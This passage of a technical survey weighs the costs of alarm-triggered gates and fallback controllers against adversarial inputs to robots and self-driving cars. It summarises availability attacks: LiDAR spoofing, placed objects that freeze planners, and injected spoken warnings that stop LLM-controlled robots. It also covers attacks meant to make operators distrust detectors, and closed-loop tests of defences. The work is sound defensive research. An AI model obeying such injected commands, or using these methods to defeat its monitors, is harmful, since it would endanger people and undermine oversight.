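| d | Share of failing runs with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| T_f | Average length of those failing runs if nothing stops them | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of the alarm in those runs | Step 133.0 | Step 129.3 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.1 / 97 | 0.1 / 112 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 | Step 62.7 |
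| T_s | Average length that the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.00 steps | 128.87 steps |
| C_never | Average cost of completing a task if the robot ignores all alarms | 0.2972 resets | 0.2551 resets |
| f* | Break-even false alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| f | Measured false alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The value of c means that a successful run of median length costs a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves the 87 steps between step 133 and the time limit, which are worth 87 × 0.1 / 97 ≈ 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs one reset and a new attempt, minus the steps that the robot no longer has to make in the old one:

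Δ + C_never = 1 + (0.1 / 97) × (61.9 − 116.00) + 0.2972 ≈ 1.241 resets

One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

f* = (0.1372 / 0.8628) × (0.879 × 0.090) / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%

The monitor's actual rate was seven times as high. In 1,000 attempts, it would stop about 121 failing runs, saving 11 resets. It would also stop about 63 runs that would have succeeded, adding 78 resets. Across the 800 tasks the robot still completes, the net increase is 0.0835 resets per task (95% confidence interval 0.0294 to 0.1392).

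Even with an ideal detector, which identifies every failure at the first step, acting on alarms is worth it only if the false alarm rate is no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. Within each range, the limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

The researchers had set the thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on separate validation runs, so the rates of 7.25% and 7.04% also show drift from that target. The drift was much larger for one of the monitors that read hidden activations, with an average false alarm rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

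When an alarm triggered the gentler recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Still, on the two main test sets, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than ignoring the alarms. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight resulting combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 had a cost only 0.0038 resets per task higher than never stopping, so it did better than the monitor in the worked example.

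Alarms were worth more when failures were common. On a weakened robot that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor saved the equivalent of 0.043 resets per task. This follows from the factor p / (1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The factor is 0.16 at a failure rate of 13.72% and 0.52 at 34%. For attacks that affect one run in 100,000, it is 0.00001, so saving time alone could not justify a gate.

All 262 failures were timeouts, in which the robot ran out of steps. This makes detection look easier than it is, because failing runs are longer than successful ones, and the number of steps alone separated the two groups perfectly. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the AUC of the simplest monitor fell from 97.9% to 63.7%. The losses counted also leave out damage. A robot that runs out of time wastes at most 220 steps, while one that hits a person with its arm does harm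 that a reset can't undo.

### When a missed attack can injure someone

The formula can be rewritten to include such harm. Let B be the total benefit of a correct alarm and K the total cost of a false one, in the same units:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × B / K

In the worked case, B is 0.090 resets and K is 1.241. Now suppose that an attacker targets one run in 10,000 of a factory arm, and that a gate detects 90% of these runs. At a false alarm rate of 1% of runs, and with the same K, the gate breaks even if B is

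0.01 × 1.241 / (0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 138 resets

If each reset takes a worker one minute, the resets take a little over two hours in total. Preventing even a minor injury is worth more than that, so the gate would be worthwhile if a fair share of these attacks would otherwise hurt someone. Many false alarms are acceptable here because stopping the arm rarely hurts anyone.

For a car, K includes injuries as well. Suppose that one drive in 100,000 passes an adversarial patch, the gate detects 90% of patches, and blocking lowers the probability of a crash by 20 percentage points in those cases. An unnecessary stop on the motorway causes a crash once in 1,000 times. If crashes are the only cost, then

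f* ≈ 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.001 = 0.18%

The gate can stop at most about one harmless drive in 560 before it causes more crashes than it prevents. If each drive lasts an hour, that is one false stop in 40 million frames. If the fallback only slows the car, and one unnecessary slowdown in 10,000 causes a crash, the acceptable rate rises to 1.8% of drives, provided that slowing prevents as many crashes from attacks as stopping does. All of these probabilities are invented, and a manufacturer would have difficulty measuring them. The result also depends directly on p, which an attacker can change from one day to the next.

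### Attackers who want the alarm

An attacker may want to stop the machine rather than misdirect it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe this risk for systems that check a network's output and use a fallback if the check fails. If the system uses the fallback for a share a of its inputs, its average usefulness and cost are

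u_total = (1 − a) u_model + a u_fallback

c_total = c_model + a c_fallback

If the network takes 10 milliseconds and the fallback is a person who takes ten seconds, the average time per input is 110 milliseconds when 1% of inputs go to the fallback and about five seconds when 50% do. An attacker who can raise that share can therefore overload the people who handle the fallback without causing any wrong outputs. Lorenz and colleagues raised it by tampering with the training data. Adding 1% of manipulated images lowered the share of outputs that passed the check by up to 95 percentage points when a small trigger pattern was in view. Without the trigger, the system seemed normal.

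Other attacks need no access to the system's training. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ordinary objects that make a self-driving car stop unnecessarily. They tested the planning programs of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (in two versions) and Autoware. They wrote rules for normal driving, for example that a car should not stop for a box lying entirely outside the lane. A search program then moved virtual boxes, bicycles, cars and pedestrians within these rules, towards positions that brought the planner closer to a wrong decision.

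The search found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. The table describes four cases.

| System | What the attacker does | Why the planner reacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Puts an object just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 m wide | A safety margin of 0.4 m on each side leaves 1.9 m for a car 2.11 m wide | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Puts a cardboard box on each side of a single-lane road | The margin is 1.2 m on each side | The car stops about 10 m before the boxes |
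| Apollo | Parks two bicycles beside a junction with four stop signs | The planner waits for bicycles within 5 m of a lane's centre, as if they had arrived first | The car never leaves the stop line |
| Apollo | Follows closely in the same lane | The planner counts a vehicle as being in the next lane if it is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre | The car never changes lanes |

In the Autoware simulation, the car was still waiting after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move on. They also drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane and recorded the car's laser scans. When they fed the recordings to Autoware, it produced a stop decision in every frame.

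Eight of the nine flaws came from overly cautious settings, and the ninth was probably a programming error. The planner had the correct position of every object, so an adversarial-input detector would have had nothing to detect. Wan and colleagues note that smaller margins would remove some of the flaws but could make collisions more likely. They suggest varying the margins with speed, since a slow car needs less room.

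An attacker can also make a car detect an obstacle that does not exist. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) calculated where a laser should add false points to a car's LiDAR scan to make the Apollo driving software detect a vehicle just ahead. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time on recorded scans. In Apollo's simulator, the planner cut the car's speed from 43 km/h to zero within one second. In another test, a car waiting at a red light stayed stopped after the light turned green.

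The simulator doesn't model the car's physics, so the simulated car does exactly what the planner decides. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires braking at about 12 m/s², which is more than most road cars can manage. At 8 m/s², the stop would take 1.5 seconds and nine metres. The experiment therefore shows that the planner decided to brake as hard as possible, but not that a real car could stop that quickly.

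In a later test, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues projected a false wall in front of a real vehicle that Autoware was driving at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The method also added more than 1,000 false points to the scan of a car moving at 60 km/h. It requires a laser scanner with predictable pulse timing, and newer models prevent it by randomizing that timing. Random timing would probably not stop the mirror attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), because a mirror reflects the scanner's own pulses. The mirrors produced phantom obstacles, and the driving software made emergency stops for these too.

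Robots that respond to speech have a similar weakness. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, inserted short warnings into the transcript of what a simulated household robot hears. Across four AI models and seven sets of protective instructions, "robot must stop immediately" stopped the robot in 33.9% of trials. A warning about a child approaching stopped it in 2.0%, probably because the camera image showed no child. A warning about an overheating motor, which would not show on camera, stopped it in 10.9%. None of the protective instructions made the attacks less successful without making the robot less responsive to real dangers.

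The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) places such forced stops in a separate class of attack that includes FreezeVLA, which alters camera images so that a vision-language-action model stops producing movements. Steinberg and Gal put its success rate at 76.2%. In *Not an Accident* (2026), the attacker only gives a humanoid robot an additional, harmless task. That task leads the robot to a position where its own safety filter prevents it from finishing its original task.

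### How a blocking gate adds to the problem

With a blocking gate, an attacker can stop the lane-keeping car using any printed pattern that gets a high detector score. Without the gate, the pattern would have to make the perception network produce an output that leads to braking. A well-known patch from an old research paper might work best against the gate, because designers often train detectors on such patches.

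A better detector lets an attacker force stops more reliably by showing it a known patch. If three rejections in a row trigger a stop, and the detector rejects 90% of the frames in which the patch appears, a patch that stays in view for 40 frames is almost certain to cause one. The false alarm rate measured on clean data doesn't limit how often an attacker can cause these stops, because it covers only chance errors.

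An attacker may also cause false alarms to make people stop trusting the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) does this to text classifiers by altering a message so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. A moderator who checks the message finds nothing wrong, and after enough such cases may ignore the detector or switch it off. A harmless poster that repeatedly triggers warnings in a car could have the same effect on its driver, and a real attack could follow.

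### What limits these attacks

People can already stop a self-driving car by stepping in front of it or leaving a box in its lane. The gate adds a new danger only if it makes the stop easier to cause, harder to trace or more harmful, for example if a sticker on a motorway sign could trigger hard braking. A lock that refuses entry when it detects a suspicious pattern gives an attacker little new ability, because taping over the camera would also block entry.

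The fallback also determines how much the attacker gains. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with moderate braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 104 metres to stop. If it first detects a roadside patch from 50 metres away, it passes the patch while still moving, and the gate can return control once the scores are normal again. At 43 km/h, the car needs only 24 metres. Even if the gate takes half a second to react, the car stops about 20 metres before the patch, which stays in view and keeps the gate closed. In city traffic, slowing to walking pace instead of stopping would let the car get past the patch, if another sensor can guide it.

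A detector that recognises known patches by their appearance rejects them even if they don't affect the perception network. A score based on the stability of the network's output, such as VisionGuard's, should stay low for a pattern the network ignores. A gate could also cover the suspicious region and recalculate the command. If the steering angle stays the same, the car has little reason to stop. An adaptive attacker could still look for a pattern that makes the output unstable, but that is harder than reusing an old patch.

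Requiring a second sensor to confirm a danger before the car stops fully would defeat many attacks on a single sensor. It would not help against the cardboard boxes, which are real and visible to every sensor. The confirmation also has to be independent. In Steinberg and Gal's experiments, two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same warning repeated, because the models treated them as separate evidence even though both came through the same microphone. If the second sensor cannot detect what the attack has changed, such as the position of a painted line, a car that waits for its confirmation carries out the wrong command.

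The number of remote operators may limit how many stops a fleet can handle. Suppose that 1,000 cars each make one false stop every 100 hours, and each stop takes an operator five minutes. One operator can just handle the resulting ten stops an hour. If a single patch on a busy road stops another 200 cars an hour, the fleet needs 17 more operators. Remote help can also fail. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo robotaxi for more than ten minutes. The car called for remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and a roadside team had to come. But the company running a fleet can notice that several cars have stopped at the same place, send someone to remove the patch and route other cars around it in the meantime.

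## What tests of whole systems have found

Good detection rates do not guarantee that acting on alarms helps, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found with robot arms. Closed-loop tests measure this more directly because they count crashes, lane departures or completed tasks. They also show whether the fallback works and whether other safety functions interfere with it.

### Emergency braking, drivers and a learned controller

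In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) and caught up with a slower vehicle in six situations, including one where another car cut in and one where the vehicle ahead braked to a stop.

The attacks imitated two kinds of adversarial patch. A patch on the back of the vehicle ahead makes the perception network misjudge the distance to it, and a patch on the road changes the curve that the car tries to follow. The researchers changed the network's outputs directly instead of using patched images, and took the size of each change from earlier studies of patches. The distance error was 10 metres when the vehicle ahead was within 80 metres, and rose to 38 metres when it was within 20 metres. The curvature error was 3%, which could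 change the steering angle by up to 10 degrees.

The attacks supplied a wrong distance, a wrong curvature, or both, with 120 runs for each of the three cases. Without protection, every attacked run ended in an accident, meaning a collision or a departure from the lane. In 120 runs without an attack, there were 12 accidents, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly.

Chen and colleagues then added these protections, alone and in combination:

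- Automatic emergency braking used either the falsified distance or a correct one from an independent sensor.
- A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger.
- Command limits blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s².
- A learned controller took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's.

The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

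| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Automatic braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and braking on falsified data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits and braking with independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
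| Learned controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The braking program divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. At a speed of v metres per second, it starts to brake when that time falls below v/3.8 seconds and brakes with full force below v/9.8 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 22.4 m/s, 19 metres behind a vehicle that is 8.9 m/s slower. The time to collision is 2.1 seconds, which is below the limit of 2.3 seconds for full braking. If an attack adds 38 metres to the distance, the calculated time rises to 6.4 seconds, which is above the 5.9 seconds at which braking starts, so the program does not brake.

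The learned controller, a neural network that predicted accelerator and steering commands from the last 0.2 seconds of driving, worked much like a gate. A running sum tracked the differences between its commands and OpenPilot's. When the sum exceeded a threshold, the learned controller took over until the two sets of commands agreed again.

It received correct sensor data even during an attack, yet it prevented fewer accidents than the driver in all three conditions. When the distance was wrong, it reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. The switch therefore seems to have worked in most runs, and the main weakness was the fallback's poor lane keeping. The fallback was trained only on fault-free driving, so it may not have learned to recover from the positions an attack produces.

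Emergency braking is a much simpler task because it needs only a distance and a closing speed and involves no steering. The emergency brake had a large advantage over the learned controller only when it had an independent sensor. When given falsified data, it did worse than the controller when the distances were wrong and about equally well in the other two conditions.

Braking prevented about 40% of the accidents with a wrong curvature, although it cannot correct the steering. In those runs the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes before the car left its lane. The brakes would not have engaged on an empty road.

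Drivers who reacted faster prevented more lane departures. When the curvature was wrong, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40.0% at 3.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues also tested slippery roads, with the driver, the command limits and braking based on falsified data all active. When they cut friction by 75%, roughly as on ice, the share of curvature accidents prevented fell from 47.3% to 18.3%.

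The safety functions also interfered with each other. With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but adding the command limits and automatic braking lowered this to 50.0% or 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking taking priority over the driver, which can prevent the driver from steering back into the lane.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The driver with command limits but no automatic braking prevented only 38.3%, so adding automatic braking to that combination improved the result. The researchers did not test the driver with automatic braking alone, which would have helped separate the two effects. A gate would add another function to the order of priority, and a fallback that overrides the driver could cause the same conflict.

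These attacks did not adapt to the protections. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the most dangerous moments to attack and recalculated the changes to the camera images as the car drove. Their attack succeeded in 82.6% of simulated runs despite a driver and emergency braking. These two protections stopped all the simpler attacks in the comparison.

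### Labelling images by where they lead

A perception error does not always cause a wrong movement. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests of driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on simulated driving. An adversarial example made one program's neural network predict a left turn, but the program's GPS-based rules cancelled it. A gate that rejected every misread image would sometimes interrupt a machine that was about to move correctly.

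Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a detector to predict whether an image would lead to an accident. They used a simulated Cessna that taxied along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network used each image from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line and which way it was pointing. A simple controller then steered the aircraft towards the line. The system failed if the aircraft left the runway.

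To label the training images, the researchers calculated a backward reachable tube. This is the set of all states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a set time, here eight seconds, if it keeps using the same controller. A state is the aircraft's position and direction.

The program calculates the set backwards in time, starting at the end of the eight seconds, when the set contains only states off the runway. A moment earlier, the set also includes any state in which the controller's next command would take the aircraft into one of those states. The program repeats this step until it has covered all eight seconds.

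In mathematical terms, it calculates

V(x) = min l(s(τ)), over all times τ from 0 to 8 seconds

where s(τ) is the aircraft's state after τ seconds if it starts from x. The function l gives the distance to the edge of the runway and is negative outside it. If the aircraft passes through distances of 3, 1 and −0.5 metres, V is at most −0.5, so the starting state is unsafe.

The calculation requires the controller's command in every state, and that command depends on the camera image. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a flight simulator to produce images for a grid of about one million states and recorded the command for each. They did this for all 12 combinations of three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They then took 20,000 random states from each combination and labelled an image as a failure if its state was in the unsafe set.

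These labels can differ widely from those based on perception errors. Suppose the aircraft is three metres right of the centre line and the network estimates five. The aircraft still turns left towards the line, and later images can correct the error. If the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing outwards, a much smaller error can take it off the runway. In the simulations, some states with large estimation errors were harmless, while some with small errors led to failures.

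Measuring disagreement between networks did not solve this problem. The researchers trained five versions of the perception network, and all five sometimes agreed on a wrong estimate that led the aircraft off the runway. In other states, the networks disagreed even though the aircraft would have been safe.

Unusual or dark images were not always dangerous. On one runway in the morning, the network mistook a side marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was hard to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point.

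The detector, an image classifier trained on the 240,000 labelled images, was tested at a new time of day on the three runways from the training set and two new ones. It rejected 90.3% to 97.4% of the failure images, and 89.7% to 98.2% of all its decisions were correct. Most of its mistakes came near the boundary of the unsafe set, where two almost identical images can lead to opposite outcomes. It also had trouble with yellow lines on a new runway, because the training images contained none.

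The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each rejected image, and normal control resumed with the next accepted image. On one runway, this reduced the unsafe set from 25.75% to 18.24% of the states considered. The detector and fallback lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 steps per second.

This fallback acts slowly. At 25 images a second, the detector must reject every image for 20 seconds to stop the aircraft from 5 m/s, and the aircraft travels 50 metres in that time. Slowing down still helps, because the controller sets the aircraft's turn rate, so the aircraft can turn more tightly at a lower speed. A slower aircraft also takes longer to reach the edge, so if the second calculation had the same time limit as the first, some states may have left the unsafe set only because the time ran out.

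The calculation also counts all states equally, including positions at the very edge of the runway that a taxiing aircraft would rarely reach, so the reduction does not measure how much accidents would fall.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the work with a stricter threshold. They used calibration images with known failures to set it so that the detector should reject at least 99.5% of such images. This guarantee holds if new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images.

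The test used a new time of day and included the two new runways, so it did not meet that condition. On average, the stricter threshold raised the share of failure images rejected from 98.0% to 99.2% and lowered the share of correct decisions from 94.3% to 89.8%. On the new runway at San Francisco, only 70.1% to 72.3% of decisions were correct. The detector rejected 99.9% of failure images there, so nearly all its errors were false alarms.

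With this detector and the same slow-down rule, the unsafe set shrank from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. The later study also calculated the set with a neural network instead of a grid, so the improvement over 2023 may not come from the detector alone. A second fallback replaced the camera's estimate with a noisy simulated GPS position whenever the detector rejected an image. This also shrank the unsafe set considerably, but Chakraborty and colleagues give no figure.

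Neither study includes an adversarial attack. Their unsafe sets reflect the network's errors on ordinary images, but an attack can cause an error in a state that would otherwise be safe. An adaptive attacker could also try to fool the detector. The test of Fallback-Safe MPC on a similar taxiing aircraft has the same limitation because it covered only bad weather and darkness.

### A scaled vehicle with a backup perception module

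Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a physical QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle. They tested one attack on a sensor and one on software, but connected a fallback only in the software test.

In the sensor attack, a laser blinded the depth camera that the vehicle needed to detect obstacles and brake. This is an attack on the input, but it overwhelms the sensor instead of misleading the network with a calculated pattern. The researchers trained several classifiers to recognise the attack from data about the vehicle's behaviour. The best one, a random forest, detected 89.4% of the attacked samples, and 80.1% of its alarms were correct. The dataset had almost equal numbers of normal and attacked samples, so about 22% of normal samples set off false alarms.

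A separate threshold test gave a false alarm rate of 3.98% and no missed attacks. In that test, 78% of the samples came from attacks, compared with 49% in the full dataset. Tsai and colleagues do not explain why the results are so much better or report whether detecting the laser prevented a collision.

In the software attack, the researchers changed the model and settings files of the vehicle's object-recognition network. A monitoring program calculated a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anything in them changes, and compared it with a stored value. If the two differed, the vehicle switched to a verified backup perception module and restored the original files.

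The monitor found every change, at vehicle speeds between 0.5 and 1.75 m/s. In one example, it took 30 milliseconds to detect the change and two more milliseconds to restore the files. In a driving test at 0.33 m/s, the researchers tampered with the software after ten seconds. The vehicle continued on the backup module and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

This shows that a small vehicle can switch perception modules without an emergency stop. It provides no evidence about adversarial patches, which leave the files and their hashes unchanged. If the backup contains a clean copy of the same network, a patch will fool it too.

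### When the detector triggers the response

Few closed-loop tests published in 2025 and 2026 let an adversarial-input detector itself trigger the machine's response. The clearest example is Wang, Xu and Li's test of a detector that compares the arm position a robot model perceives with the position the joint sensors measure.

After an alarm, their program finds the squares of the camera image that contribute most to the mismatch, ignoring those where the arm should be. It hides the worst squares from the vision network and recalculates the score, repeating this until the score falls below the threshold or it has hidden a set maximum number of squares. The robot then acts on the rest of the image, so the response is closer to discarding part of an input than to blocking a command.

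The table shows the range of success rates over four families of simulated tasks, with 100 runs in each.

| Robot model and condition | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 53% to 78% | 55% to 79% |
| OpenVLA, seven adversarial patches | 0% to 10% | 42% to 75% |
| OpenVLA, picture of a second arm | 1% to 7% | 40% to 70% |
| π0, no attack | 85% to 95% | 85% to 94% |
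| π0, most effective patch | 8% to 40% | 82% to 97% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance. When there was no attack, it changed the results by at most three percentage points, which suggests that false alarms were rare or did little harm. According to the description of the experiment, these runs used only attacks that the detector had caught, so the results may leave out the effect of missed attacks.

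Wang, Xu and Li also tested a real arm, which had to put a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the patch present and the defence on, the detector caught the attack in all 20 attempts, and the arm succeeded in 16. The researchers do not report how the real arm performed with the defence on and no patch in view, which would show how much false alarms affect its performance.

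They did test an adaptive attacker, but only in simulation, with one type of patch and one family of tasks. The attacker tried to mislead OpenVLA while keeping the detector's score low. When the attacker gave little weight to the score, the patch misled OpenVLA but the detector caught it. As the attacker gave the score more weight, the patch became harder to detect but eventually did no more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that a detector can withstand one adaptive attack and fail against a better one.

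Wu and colleagues found that robots often fail to recover even after the patch is gone, so the alarm's timing may matter. Wang, Xu and Li do not report how success changes if the alarm comes late.

RECLAIM and AdROD also respond while the machine is running, but neither hands control to a separate fallback controller. RECLAIM, by Zhu and colleagues, repairs images. Wu and colleagues tested AdROD with a simulated car at a stop sign. Under one attack, RECLAIM raised success to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for PAD, an earlier method that finds and removes patches.

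*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tests detectors on a simulated drone swarm. With the detectors, the share of time slots in which the drones carried out exactly the assignment the attacker wanted fell from 6.6% to 0.1%. This figure excludes partial success for the attacker, which the study measures separately through the cost to the swarm.

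Other work tests the attack in a closed loop but not the defence. *AD²* reports attacks on two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic offences. When the attack blurred every camera image, the score fell from 100 to 0.13 for Transfuser and from 74 to 1.5 for Interfuser. When it blurred only about two images a second, the score was 36 for Transfuser and 70 for Interfuser.

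Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its commands, which the researchers think explains why the attacks harmed it less overall. The same controller made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. Chance also has a large influence on the scores because the test used only one route. In one test with distorted images, Interfuser scored 100, more than it did without an attack.

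The detector in *AD²* correctly classified all 4,450 test images, taking 0.16 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card. The images came from recorded drives and contained the same three kinds of attack as the training set. The researchers suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller, but leave this and adaptive attackers to future work.

The table compares the main studies. None of them tested an adaptive attacker against a detector that switches a real machine to a separate fallback controller.

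| Study | Attack or fault | Check and response | Adaptive attacker | Real hardware | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | False distances and curves in OpenPilot | Emergency braking, driver or learned controller | No | No | Patched images, roads with no vehicle ahead |
| Gupta and colleagues | Ordinary perception errors on a taxiing aircraft | Image classifier slows the aircraft | No | No | Any attack |
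| Chakraborty and colleagues | Ordinary perception errors on a taxiing aircraft | Image classifier slows the aircraft or switches to GPS | No | No | Any attack |
| Tsai and colleagues, sensor test | Laser aimed at a depth camera | Detection only | No | Small vehicle | Effect of an alarm on driving |
| Tsai and colleagues, software test | Altered perception files | File check switches to a backup module | No | Small vehicle | Any attack on the input |
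| Wang, Xu and Li | Adversarial patches and a picture of a second arm | Mismatch with joint sensors hides parts of the image | In simulation only | Robot arm, 20 attempts per condition | Attacks on object perception, false alarms on the real arm |
| Zhu and colleagues | Adversarial patches | Changes in the model's attention guide image repair | No | No | A separate fallback |
| *AD²* | Blurred, distorted or altered camera images | Detection on recorded images only | No | No | Any response to an alarm |
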